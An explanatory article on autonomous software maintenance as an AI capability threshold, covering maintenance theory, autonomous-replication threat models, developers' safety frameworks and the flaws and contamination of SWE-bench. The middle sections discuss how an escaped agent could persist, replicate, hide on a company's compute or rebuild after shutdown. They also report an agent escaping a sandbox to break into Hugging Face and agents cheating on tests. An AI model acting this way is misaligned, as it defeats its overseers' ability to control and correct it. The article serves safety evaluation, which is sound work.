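# Autonomous software maintenance as a capability threshold for AI agents

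## What is autonomous software maintenance, and what would a threshold for it be?

Software maintenance is the work of keeping a program useful after its release. In autonomous software maintenance, an AI agent does this work over a long period, from noticing a fault to putting a checked repair into service, without a human carrying out or approving the steps. The agent is a coding agent, which is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a decision or a safeguard when a model reaches it.

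### What maintenance consists of

Engineers usually sort maintenance by the reason for the change. The final draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), lists four main kinds. Corrective maintenance fixes discovered problems. Preventive maintenance fixes latent faults before they appear in the live system. Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its environment changes, and perfective maintenance makes it better for its users or easier to work on. The draft adds a further kind for new features. It classes emergency maintenance as corrective, and defines it as a hurried change that keeps a system at least partly running until a proper repair is ready.

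Software needs adaptive maintenance even when nobody wants anything new from it, because almost every program depends on things that change outside its own code. These include the operating system, libraries (code that other people wrote and still change) and often services that other companies run. IEEE's *Software maintenance* lists operating-system upgrades, database migrations and changes to external interfaces as typical triggers. Certificates, the files that prove a website's identity to a browser, also expire, and browsers warn visitors away if nobody renews them. Security researchers also find holes in code that had looked fine for years.

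Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady drew a set of "laws of software evolution" from this experience, which they began to publish in 1974. The laws concern programs that form part of some human activity, such as a payroll system, rather than programs that solve a fixed puzzle. Under the law of continuing change, such a system becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, it grows more complex unless somebody works to contain the complexity. Under a law from 1996, its quality will appear to decline without rigorous upkeep. "Law" is a strong word for generalisations from watching software projects, but the one about complexity matters a good deal for an agent that works alone for months, because each hasty repair can make the next one harder. Programmers call that extra work technical debt. *Meir Lehman on maintainability and software development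 lifecycle* reproduces a 1980 passage in which Lehman argued that the cost of a single change must start low and grow as little as possible while the system ages.

People often estimate that maintenance makes up 60 to 80% of software's lifetime cost. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents maintain code over many rounds of changes, attributes that range to Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*. O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule* gives an average of 60% and a range of 40 to 80%, while IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* gives "over half". Estimates agree less than these figures suggest. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists eight from 1979 to 2000 that range from over 50% to over 90%, but they are shares of different things, including staff time, engineering effort, and the entire information-systems budget of large companies. The US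 Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025) reports that federal agencies typically spend about 80% of their IT money on operating and maintaining existing systems, but that includes far more than changing code.

A blog post on The Shape of Code, *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), disputes the claim. In two sets of data on IBM mainframe software, its author found an average of 0.81 dollars of maintenance for each dollar of development, which would make maintenance about 45% of the total. He suspects that survivorship bias explains the higher figures. Most applications are retired early and cost little to maintain, while a few stay in use for a long time and cost a great deal, so a survey of software now in use will mostly cover the expensive ones. He calculates that about 79% of the applications under maintenance at any moment have a ratio above one, and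 51% have a ratio above five. The calculation assumes that maintenance costs the same every year, which he concedes is its weak point, and mainframe software may not resemble other software.

Surviving systems are probably the right population for autonomous maintenance, since the question is about keeping a running system running. The traditional range seems plausible for them, but it is a poor guide to how hard the job is because much of the money goes to improvements. Koskinen cites a 1981 survey in which about 65% of maintenance was perfective, and an agent that only had to keep a service running could skip a lot of that work.

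### One pass through the maintenance loop

According to the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, maintenance means monitoring whether a system can still deliver its service, recording incidents, taking action and confirming that the service is back. For a live service, this becomes a loop of detecting, diagnosing, patching, testing, deploying, verifying and, if needed, rolling back.

Suppose a small company sells concert tickets through a website. Its code sits in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. The code uses an outside library to read dates. One night a scheduled job updates that library to a version that rejects any date without a time zone. The company practises continuous integration, meaning a program automatically builds the software and runs its tests after every change. All the tests pass, because every date in them happens to have a time zone. The update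 then goes live, a step called deployment, and orders from the company's old phone app begin to fail because the app leaves out the time zone.

This is a regression, meaning that something worked before a change and fails after it. Chen and colleagues define a regression more narrowly, as a change that makes a previously passing test fail. By their definition, the ticket company has had no regression, because no test covered the case. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test that puts agents in charge of live services, deliberately includes faults of this sort. Its faulty code changes all pass the service's own unit tests before they break the running system.

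Detection comes first. The share of failed orders climbs and an alert goes off, perhaps along with several others, since payments have also dropped. Tian and colleagues stress that on-call engineers aren't given a clear description of the incident. The engineer has to work out from noisy alerts whether there is one, and which symptoms belong together.

The next step is diagnosis. The error messages point to the date code, and the repository's history shows that only the library changed overnight. This case is easy to diagnose, but Koskinen cites studies in which maintainers spent about half their time just understanding the code they had to change.

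The maintainer could restore sales within minutes with a rollback, which puts the previous version back into service. But if the library's developers released the update to close a security hole, the rollback would reopen it and could only serve as emergency maintenance while somebody prepares a real repair. That repair is a patch, a proposed change to the code, which here fills in a time zone wherever one is missing. When a programmer submits a patch to a project for review, it becomes a pull request, which in many teams a second person must approve, though autonomous maintenance involves no second person.

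A careful maintainer then adds a test that uses an order from the old app and reruns all the earlier tests in case the patch has broken something else. Researchers who grade agents usually also keep hidden tests, automated checks that the agent cannot see and so cannot tailor its patch to. After the patched version goes live, the maintainer watches whether failed orders fall back to their usual level and stay there through the evening rush. If they don't, the maintainer restores the old version and starts the diagnosis over.

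Library updates are only one source of software failures. Tian and colleagues sample their faults in the proportions that Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2022 for incidents at a large cloud service: 27.0% code bugs, 16.4% dependencies, 15.8% infrastructure, 13.2% deployment, 12.5% configuration bugs, 10.5% database or network problems and 4.6% authentication. These figures come from one company, and a small website would have a different mix. Even so, an agent that was excellent at patching code but poor at everything else would probably struggle with many of these incidents.

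The published edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022), excludes backup, recovery and system administration because the people who operate the software normally do those jobs. An agent working alone has no separate operations staff, so autonomous maintenance has to include those jobs too. Autonomous maintenance is therefore closer to what the 2021 draft calls software sustainment, in which support, maintenance and operation happen together.

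### Routine automation and unforeseen faults

A lot of software maintenance already happens with no human present. Scheduled jobs install updates and renew certificates, supervising programs restart crashed processes, and some deployment systems roll back automatically when errors rise. Each of these follows a rule that somebody wrote in advance, linking a known symptom to a known response. Engineers call a collection of such responses a runbook.

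At the ticket company, an automatic restart would achieve nothing, because the restarted program would load the same library. An automatic rollback might restore sales before anyone woke up, but it would leave the company on an old library with a security hole until someone wrote the patch. An autonomous maintainer differs from these tools in that it can also write the patch, which means dealing with a fault that nobody has foreseen and no rule covers.

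The line between automation and autonomous maintenance is blurry in practice, because a sensible agent would write its own rules to handle routine cases. A test can still check which side an agent falls on. Tian and colleagues run a rule-based runbook with no language model alongside their agents. If a runbook did as well as the agents, the test would mostly be measuring automation. The faults also need to be new to whoever built the agent's scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, because otherwise the scaffold may already contain the answer.

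### From an ability to a threshold

A capability threshold needs a precise definition of the ability, a way to measure it, a cut-off on that measure and a consequence for crossing it. In drink-driving law, for example, the ability is fitness to drive, the measure is blood alcohol concentration, the cut-off is the legal limit, and the consequence may be the loss of a licence. For software maintenance, the ability might be defined as keeping a certain kind of service working for some months without help, and the consequence might be tighter security around the model.

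Turning a definition into a measure is called operationalisation. It replaces what people care about with something they can count, and nearly always loses something in the process. For example, Chen and colleagues want to measure maintainability, how easily code takes further changes, and they operationalise it as whether the code still works after later modifications. An agent changes the same project over many rounds, and each round gets a score based on how many tests pass. If the project starts with 60 passing tests and the target version passes 100, an agent that reaches 80 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. An agent that breaks things until only 30 pass has lost half of what worked and scores −0.5. The final score is an average over the rounds, which can give later rounds more weight so that early shortcuts lower the score more.

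That tests something a single repair cannot, but it leaves out much of the maintenance loop. The agents have no live service to watch, and the instructions forbid them to run the tests themselves because an outside program does it for them. A high score would be good evidence that an agent can keep code in a workable state, but almost no evidence that it would notice a fault in a live service on its own.

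A threshold of this kind concerns what a model can do when it tries. Whether the model would keep a system going without being asked is a separate question that needs other evidence. Inclination can still affect test scores, because a model that makes little effort will score low however capable it is. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about ability than a high one.

Permission is also distinct from ability. A company may require a human to approve every pull request, so its agents never deploy anything alone, however able they are. Dropping that rule would not change the agents' ability. A team in a hurry may let an agent deploy freely, which is evidence of the team's trust but little evidence of the agent's ability. Testers can avoid this problem by granting wide permissions inside a closed environment. Tian and colleagues give their agents tools to roll back a service or to build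 and publish a patched version, with controls that confine the agents' actions to the benchmark's own resources.

An early indicator is a result that is cheaper or easier to obtain and tends to come before the threshold is reached. People can use it to decide when to run the expensive test for the threshold itself. Success at writing single patches is an early indicator for autonomous maintenance. Some researchers in turn treat maintenance as an indicator for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of an agent to obtain resources, run copies of itself and cope with new obstacles. Anyone who mistakes an indicator for the threshold will raise the alarm too soon, but waiting for complete proof risks raising it too late.

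Several kinds of test are relevant to the maintenance loop. A repository benchmark gives an agent a real project and a written description of one problem. A long coding task requires hours of connected work towards one goal, and a maintenance sequence requires many successive changes to the same code. A live-operations test puts the agent in charge of a running service.

| Step | At the ticket company | Kind of test that covers it |
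|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert reports failing orders | Live-operations tests in which faults arrive unannounced |
| Diagnose | Error messages and the change history point to the library | Live-operations tests that check the cause the agent names; repository benchmarks in part |
| Patch | The code fills in a missing time zone | Repository benchmarks with hidden tests; long coding tasks |
| Test | A new test covers the old app, and the earlier tests still pass | Maintenance sequences that rerun earlier tests after each change, if the agent may run tests itself |
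| Deploy | The patched version replaces the running one | Live-operations tests that include a build and release pipeline |
| Verify | Failed orders return to their usual level and stay there | Live-operations tests that keep watching the symptom after the repair |
| Roll back | The previous version returns to service | Live-operations tests with faults that come from code or configuration changes |
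| Repeat for months | The next fault arrives in code that the agent has already changed | Maintenance sequences for the code; long live-operations runs for the service |

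## Why is the ability to keep software running treated as a warning sign?

The basic reason safety researchers care about maintenance is that an AI agent outside human control is still a set of running programs, which need upkeep. If neither the agent nor anyone else provides it, the first serious fault stops the agent. Some steps in this argument are weaker than others.

### From a brief escape to a lasting one

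The agent's abilities come from its weights, the numbers its model learned in training. The weights do nothing until loaded onto an inference server, the software and machines that run a trained model and return its outputs. The agent also needs a network connection, its scaffold and usually a rented machine.

This arrangement breaks over time for the same reasons the ticket company's website does. An escaped agent has no staff, so it would have to carry out the maintenance loop itself.

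An escaped system could also do more harm the longer it keeps running. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) argues that once a system can spread copies of itself outside human control, people have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Researchers call this scenario rogue replication. The copies could spend money on more copies, write better scaffolds or train more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great harm at that scale.

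A simple population model shows why maintenance matters. Suppose each copy earns enough to start a new one every two months on average, and runs for L months before a fault or a person stops it. An average copy then leaves L/2 successors. If L is one month, each generation is half the size of the last and the population dies out, whereas if L is four months, each generation is twice the size of the last. Better maintenance raises L, so it can make the population grow even if each copy earns no more per month. The model treats failures as independent, which makes the agent's survival look more likely than it is, because all the copies run the same software and one bad update could stop them all in the same week.

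The argument has several exceptions, because someone else may be keeping the agent running without knowing it. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, point out that if a model is only reachable through its developer's servers, a copied agent stops when the developer shuts those servers down. Until then, the developer's engineers do most of the upkeep. A company's engineers also do most of the upkeep for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where agents secretly use the company's own computers. An agent in that position needs to stay hidden far more than it needs to repair servers.

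People could also help the agent on purpose. Kinniment and colleagues consider the case of stolen weights, and the thief could maintain the machines too. Or the agent might need very little maintenance, since a machine can run for a long time without updates, and an agent with many copies could replace a broken one instead of repairing it.

Maintenance ability affects how long an escape could last, but an agent without it can still do damage in a short escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on the timings in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the break-in came a little over 30 hours after the escape, so it didn't require the ability to keep software running for months.

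### Would someone cut the agent off first?

People would presumably end most escapes well before any certificate expired. Operators could stop the machines, freeze payments or close accounts, and the agent's skill at maintenance would then hardly matter.

OpenAI's recent figures support this objection for agents on its own machines. After the July incident, the company expanded its monitoring, which now looks for suspicious patterns inside the model and passes them to other models and then to people. When OpenAI replayed the recorded incident through the new system, an alert went off about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the network settings. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI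 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家, OpenAI can now halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, since OpenAI ran it already knowing what had happened in July. In July, nothing was monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. Operators can cut off a model quickly only if they have already decided that it needs monitoring, which is a reason to measure abilities early.

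OpenAI's stop command also has no effect on a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. Cloud companies, banks and the police would have to stop that copy. This would be easier if the model were too large for one server, because running several servers costs more, attracts more attention and involves more parts that can fail. But many customers rent powerful servers for ordinary reasons, and checking all of them would be difficult. Blocking income from online crime might be even harder. It is unclear how long an agent would last against these efforts.

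An agent that is cut off from its server must find a new host, reinstall its software and restore its data. Skill at patching code would help little with most of that. If operators act quickly, the ability to rebuild elsewhere matters most, and routine upkeep matters only between shutdowns. Maintenance ability is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own, though an agent would still need it to keep running over time.

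### The 2023 tests of autonomous replication

Kinniment and colleagues worked at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their study is the origin of evaluations for autonomous replication and adaptation. By their definition, an agent is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
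- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy has failed and try another

The threshold deliberately does not require the agent to escape from its developer, so that the threshold would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights. It does not list upkeep either, although an agent that could reinstall itself and recover from failed strategies would have a good part of the ability that upkeep requires.

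The researchers built four agents from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included a phishing attack to trick a consenting student into giving away a password. Two tasks came close to maintenance. One was to set up an open-source language model on a rented server, and the other was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. Both are installation jobs, and no task required the agent to keep a service running over time.

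Human overseers watched the runs and intercepted actions that could have affected real people. When a model refused a task, they usually replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, because they wanted to test its ability rather than its willingness.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up in longer tasks. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions and still based its email on research about someone else with the target's name.

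Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The test's design supports this conclusion because they chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA. An agent that could replicate in the wild should have managed most or all of them, so failure was good evidence that an agent was incapable of ARA. Success would have been much weaker evidence that it was capable.

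"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" was far more cautious about future agents than about the ones it tested. It warned that its tests could not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in near-future agents, including those built on a next generation of models with perhaps 100 times the effective compute (roughly, training power adjusted for better methods). It called for further tests while those models were being trained. It also predicted that extra training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training was not aimed at replication. The models it tested are now more than three years old, and the warning has held up better than the findings about those models. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves in a test setting.

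### What developers' thresholds cover

AI developers have included replication in their safety policies, but its place in those policies has changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of capability thresholds, divided autonomy into four levels. A model would reach the top level, Critical, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy itself out past OpenAI's security, or do AI research with no human involved. OpenAI would stop developing any model still at Critical after safeguards. The lower levels depended partly on coding, so OpenAI was already using work on code repositories as an early indicator of more dangerous kinds of autonomy.

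OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category. AI self-improvement kept formal thresholds, while replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI said its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy, meaning its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough. The only response the framework lists for replication is to make it a category with thresholds again.

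| Subject | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Medium includes well-specified coding tasks on a toy repository; High requires open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase | Research category for long sequences of harmful actions without human direction |
| Replication | Surviving and replicating in the wild is Critical | Research category with no levels |
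| AI research | Fully autonomous research is Critical | High is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant; Critical is a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Software maintenance | Not in any level | Not in any threshold; replication includes acquiring resources "to maintain and scale its own operations" |

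The phrase in the last cell is the closest OpenAI comes to naming maintenance, and it concerns getting resources more than repairing anything.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a capability gets its own thresholds if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Maintenance alone would not meet these criteria, because keeping a server running harms nobody and human administrators already do it. But OpenAI also uses automated tests as proxies for thresholds, and a score set in advance can prompt a closer look. A maintenance test could plausibly serve as a proxy for replication, since maintenance may be easier to measure.

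The 2025 framework also shows why a developer would want to know the result. OpenAI lists arguments a developer could use to show that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, will not cause severe harm. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and another is that the system around it gives it no means to persist long enough to cause such harm. An agent that could maintain software unaided would undermine the first argument, and the developer would have to rely more on restricted permissions and monitoring.

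The thresholds for AI research have problems that a maintenance threshold could share. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that the fivefold speed-up comes too late because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it counts. The critique also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and doesn't give a working definition of "several months" or of a generation of progress. It proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would work on it, that the model completes half the time. This threshold would be much clearer, though somebody would have to build and time tasks of that length.

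Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Safety Framework. Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both companies put self-replication at the highest risk level in their threat models. They linked it to abilities such as surviving autonomously and "maintaining a network of AI agents", which is closer to upkeep than OpenAI's wording. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, Anthropic has a threshold of a twofold speed-up in AI research. These are outside accounts of earlier versions and may not reflect what either policy now requires.

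OpenAI's policy was also changing in late 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and judged that its Astra model had met it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes another framework, still in progress, that would require a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before a training run could continue.

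OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out safety reviews at each stage from training to release and recommends training frontier models without live internet access. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds on 30 November, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

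These changes mostly aim to catch a model early or limit what it can reach. An agent's ability to keep itself running would matter most if those measures failed.

### An ability that companies want

Companies want autonomous maintenance because upkeep takes a large share of software budgets, and they would pay for an agent that repaired faults overnight. The public has an interest in it too. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among security problems that have lasted for decades. The company wants to equip defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable AI. An agent that patched a hospital's old software would serve that goal.

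The ability to keep software running is an expected result of improving coding agents, so reaching it is not a sign that a model is trying to escape or that its developer has been careless. It could arrive as a routine product improvement, without anyone on the team thinking about replication.

The ability to keep software running becomes dangerous when an agent also has a way to escape, a supply of money and computing power, and some reason to keep running. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's study of whether agents could start rogue deployments inside AI companies, suggests that training rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find. An agent trained this way might take extra computing power just to finish a task, even if it had no wish to survive. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest test tasks. Cheating on a test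 is very different from secretly running servers for months, but it makes it harder to assume that a capable agent would never have a motive to keep itself running.

A commercial maintenance agent normally runs on machines its owner pays for and uses accounts its owner can close. If a model passed a maintenance threshold, it would be sensible to check that its owner still had this control wherever the model ran, and to test its other ARA abilities before giving it wider access.

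## What does SWE-bench Verified measure, and what does a passing score leave out?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from the history of real open-source projects. After its release in August 2024, it became the standard measure of coding agents, and AI companies reported their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as one of several tests for the Medium level of autonomy in the company's 2023 safety framework. SWE-bench Verified is a repository benchmark, so it mostly measures the patching step of the maintenance loop.

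### How a task works

Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request submitted to a software project, usually through GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It then edits the code, and a grading program applies the resulting patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing, so they catch regressions. An agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

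The tests come from the projects themselves. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI later chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The repositories average about 438,000 lines of code, and a typical task has around 50 pass-to-pass tests.

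One of the 500 tasks, django-11099, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In the bug report behind the task, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse noted that the pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of a text. A username ending in an invisible line break could therefore be accepted. Grosse suggested a new pattern and called the change trivial, and the Django project labelled the report "easy pickings".

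To fix this bug, an agent has to find the file with the two username checks and change the ending of both patterns. The original fix changed two lines. A fail-to-pass test would submit a name that ends in a line break and check that Django rejects it, while pass-to-pass tests would check that ordinary names still work. Django adopted a slightly different pattern from the one Grosse proposed, but both behave the same here, so an agent that copied his suggestion should also pass.

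A reviewer then pointed out that the human fix's new tests didn't cover a line break at the start of a name. The developer found that the old code already handled that case and put part of the old pattern back. An agent on SWE-bench Verified submits its patch without this kind of feedback from a reviewer.

Hidden tests do catch real mistakes. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which one section of the output ignored a formatting setting. The model they tested edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the error.

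### What the 500 tasks are like

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that software developers estimated an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks had an estimate above four hours. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for tasks of one to four hours.

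The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR in which engineers fixed four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and the engineers may not have known the code, but even 84 minutes is short for a software job.

The tasks are also alike. Nearly half come from Django, and five of the 12 repositories supply over 80%. According to an Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain, 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Almost all of this is corrective maintenance, and little is adaptive. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research organisation runs the benchmark, explains that each task gets a closed environment with no network access and a specified set of libraries, so nothing outside the code changes while the agent works.

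### From 2% to 97%

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. That score reflects the set-up as much as the model. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and Claude 2 had to write a patch from those files in one go instead of working as an agent. In almost half of the tasks, at one common setting, the search found none of the files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

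Better scaffolds raised scores substantially without any change of model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A test that uses a weak scaffold can therefore make a model look safely below a capability threshold that it would cross with a better scaffold.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. OpenAI gave the example of a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user filed an issue complaining that the library ignored one of its options. The maintainers retired the option and added a warning for anyone who used it. The hidden test required the exact wording of that warning, which no agent could have guessed because the issue never mentioned it.

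OpenAI worried that flawed tasks in SWE-bench would lead it to underestimate how well models could work on their own. It hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people on each, and threw out a task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

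By February 2026 the best published score had reached 80.9%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard based on the company's own tests, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and two models from other developers above 96%. All three used a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks that software developers had estimated would take one to four hours. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the leading scores leave little room for improvement.

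### Flawed tests and known answers

OpenAI had already given up on the benchmark by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix under any other name failed.
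- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent saw the report of one bug, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had a mixture of other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI chose to audit, and the share across the whole benchmark is certainly lower. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5 to 10% Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 after looking at 40 tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve.

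OpenAI described the 82 tasks it found flawed as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. If that were right, scores should have stalled at around 84%. A model that scores 97.0% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the reviewers were too pessimistic, and a stronger model can often infer from the surrounding code what the tests will require. The other explanation is that the answers were in the models' training data.

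OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation, which researchers call contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's working notes referred to Django adding a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models about every task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks. Given only the number of the Django username task and asked for its text and solution, Gemini 3 Flash returned the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. It partly paraphrased the bug report but got the changed lines right.

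OpenAI's examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing how models did on issues from before 2023 and on later ones, and found little difference for most models. But success rates were below 5%, too low for the comparison to show much.

Some of this knowledge would be useful in real work too. An experienced Django developer knows what version 4.1 added, and an agent maintaining a Django site benefits from knowing it. But the ticket company's failure came from its own old app and a new library update, so no training data would have contained the repair. The benchmark is least informative about faults nobody has fixed before, which are the ones that matter most for autonomous maintenance.

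Overly strict tests make an agent look less able than it is, which is dangerous if a developer relies on a low score as reassurance. Contamination and tests that check too little make it look more able. By late 2026, overestimating ability is the greater concern for SWE-bench Verified, because scores are already so high that strict tests can't be lowering them by much.

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. That conclusion is weakened by contamination but probably holds for short, clearly described bugs in well-known code. The benchmark was useful as an early indicator for autonomous maintenance because it showed when agents became good at single patches, but it can no longer distinguish between the leading agents.

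### The replacement and its flaws

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from both public and private repositories. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, withdrew the recommendation after about five months. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the benchmark. An automated pass flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

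Many of the problems were familiar ones, in which tests demanded unstated details. But the engineers also found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, while the agent-assisted review found 4.1%. Weak tests are the worse problem when an agent works alone, because a faulty fix that passes may be put into use, whereas an unfair test only lowers the agent's score.

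| Set of tasks | Size | Early score | Later score | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.96% (October 2023) | 20% (August 2024) | Developers screened out 68.3% of a sample of 1,699 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 33.2% (August 2024) | 97.0% (September 2026) | At least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had serious flaws |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later | About 30% of tasks are broken |

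OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but its audits relied on outside engineers and it published examples that anyone can check, including some that reflected poorly on its own model. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, because issues and pull requests come from long conversations between people and often make little sense outside them. The group behind SWE-bench has also turned to other benchmarks. The SWE-bench website lists CodeClash, which gives models a goal to pursue instead of a task, and ProgramBench, which tests whether they can write useful software from scratch, but neither description mentions software maintenance.

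### Wrong patches that pass

A bad repair can pass even when the task is fair and unfamiliar. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes this partly to the grading program, which runs only the test files that the original fix changed. Those files probably cover the issue, but a patch can also affect other parts of the program, whose tests never run.

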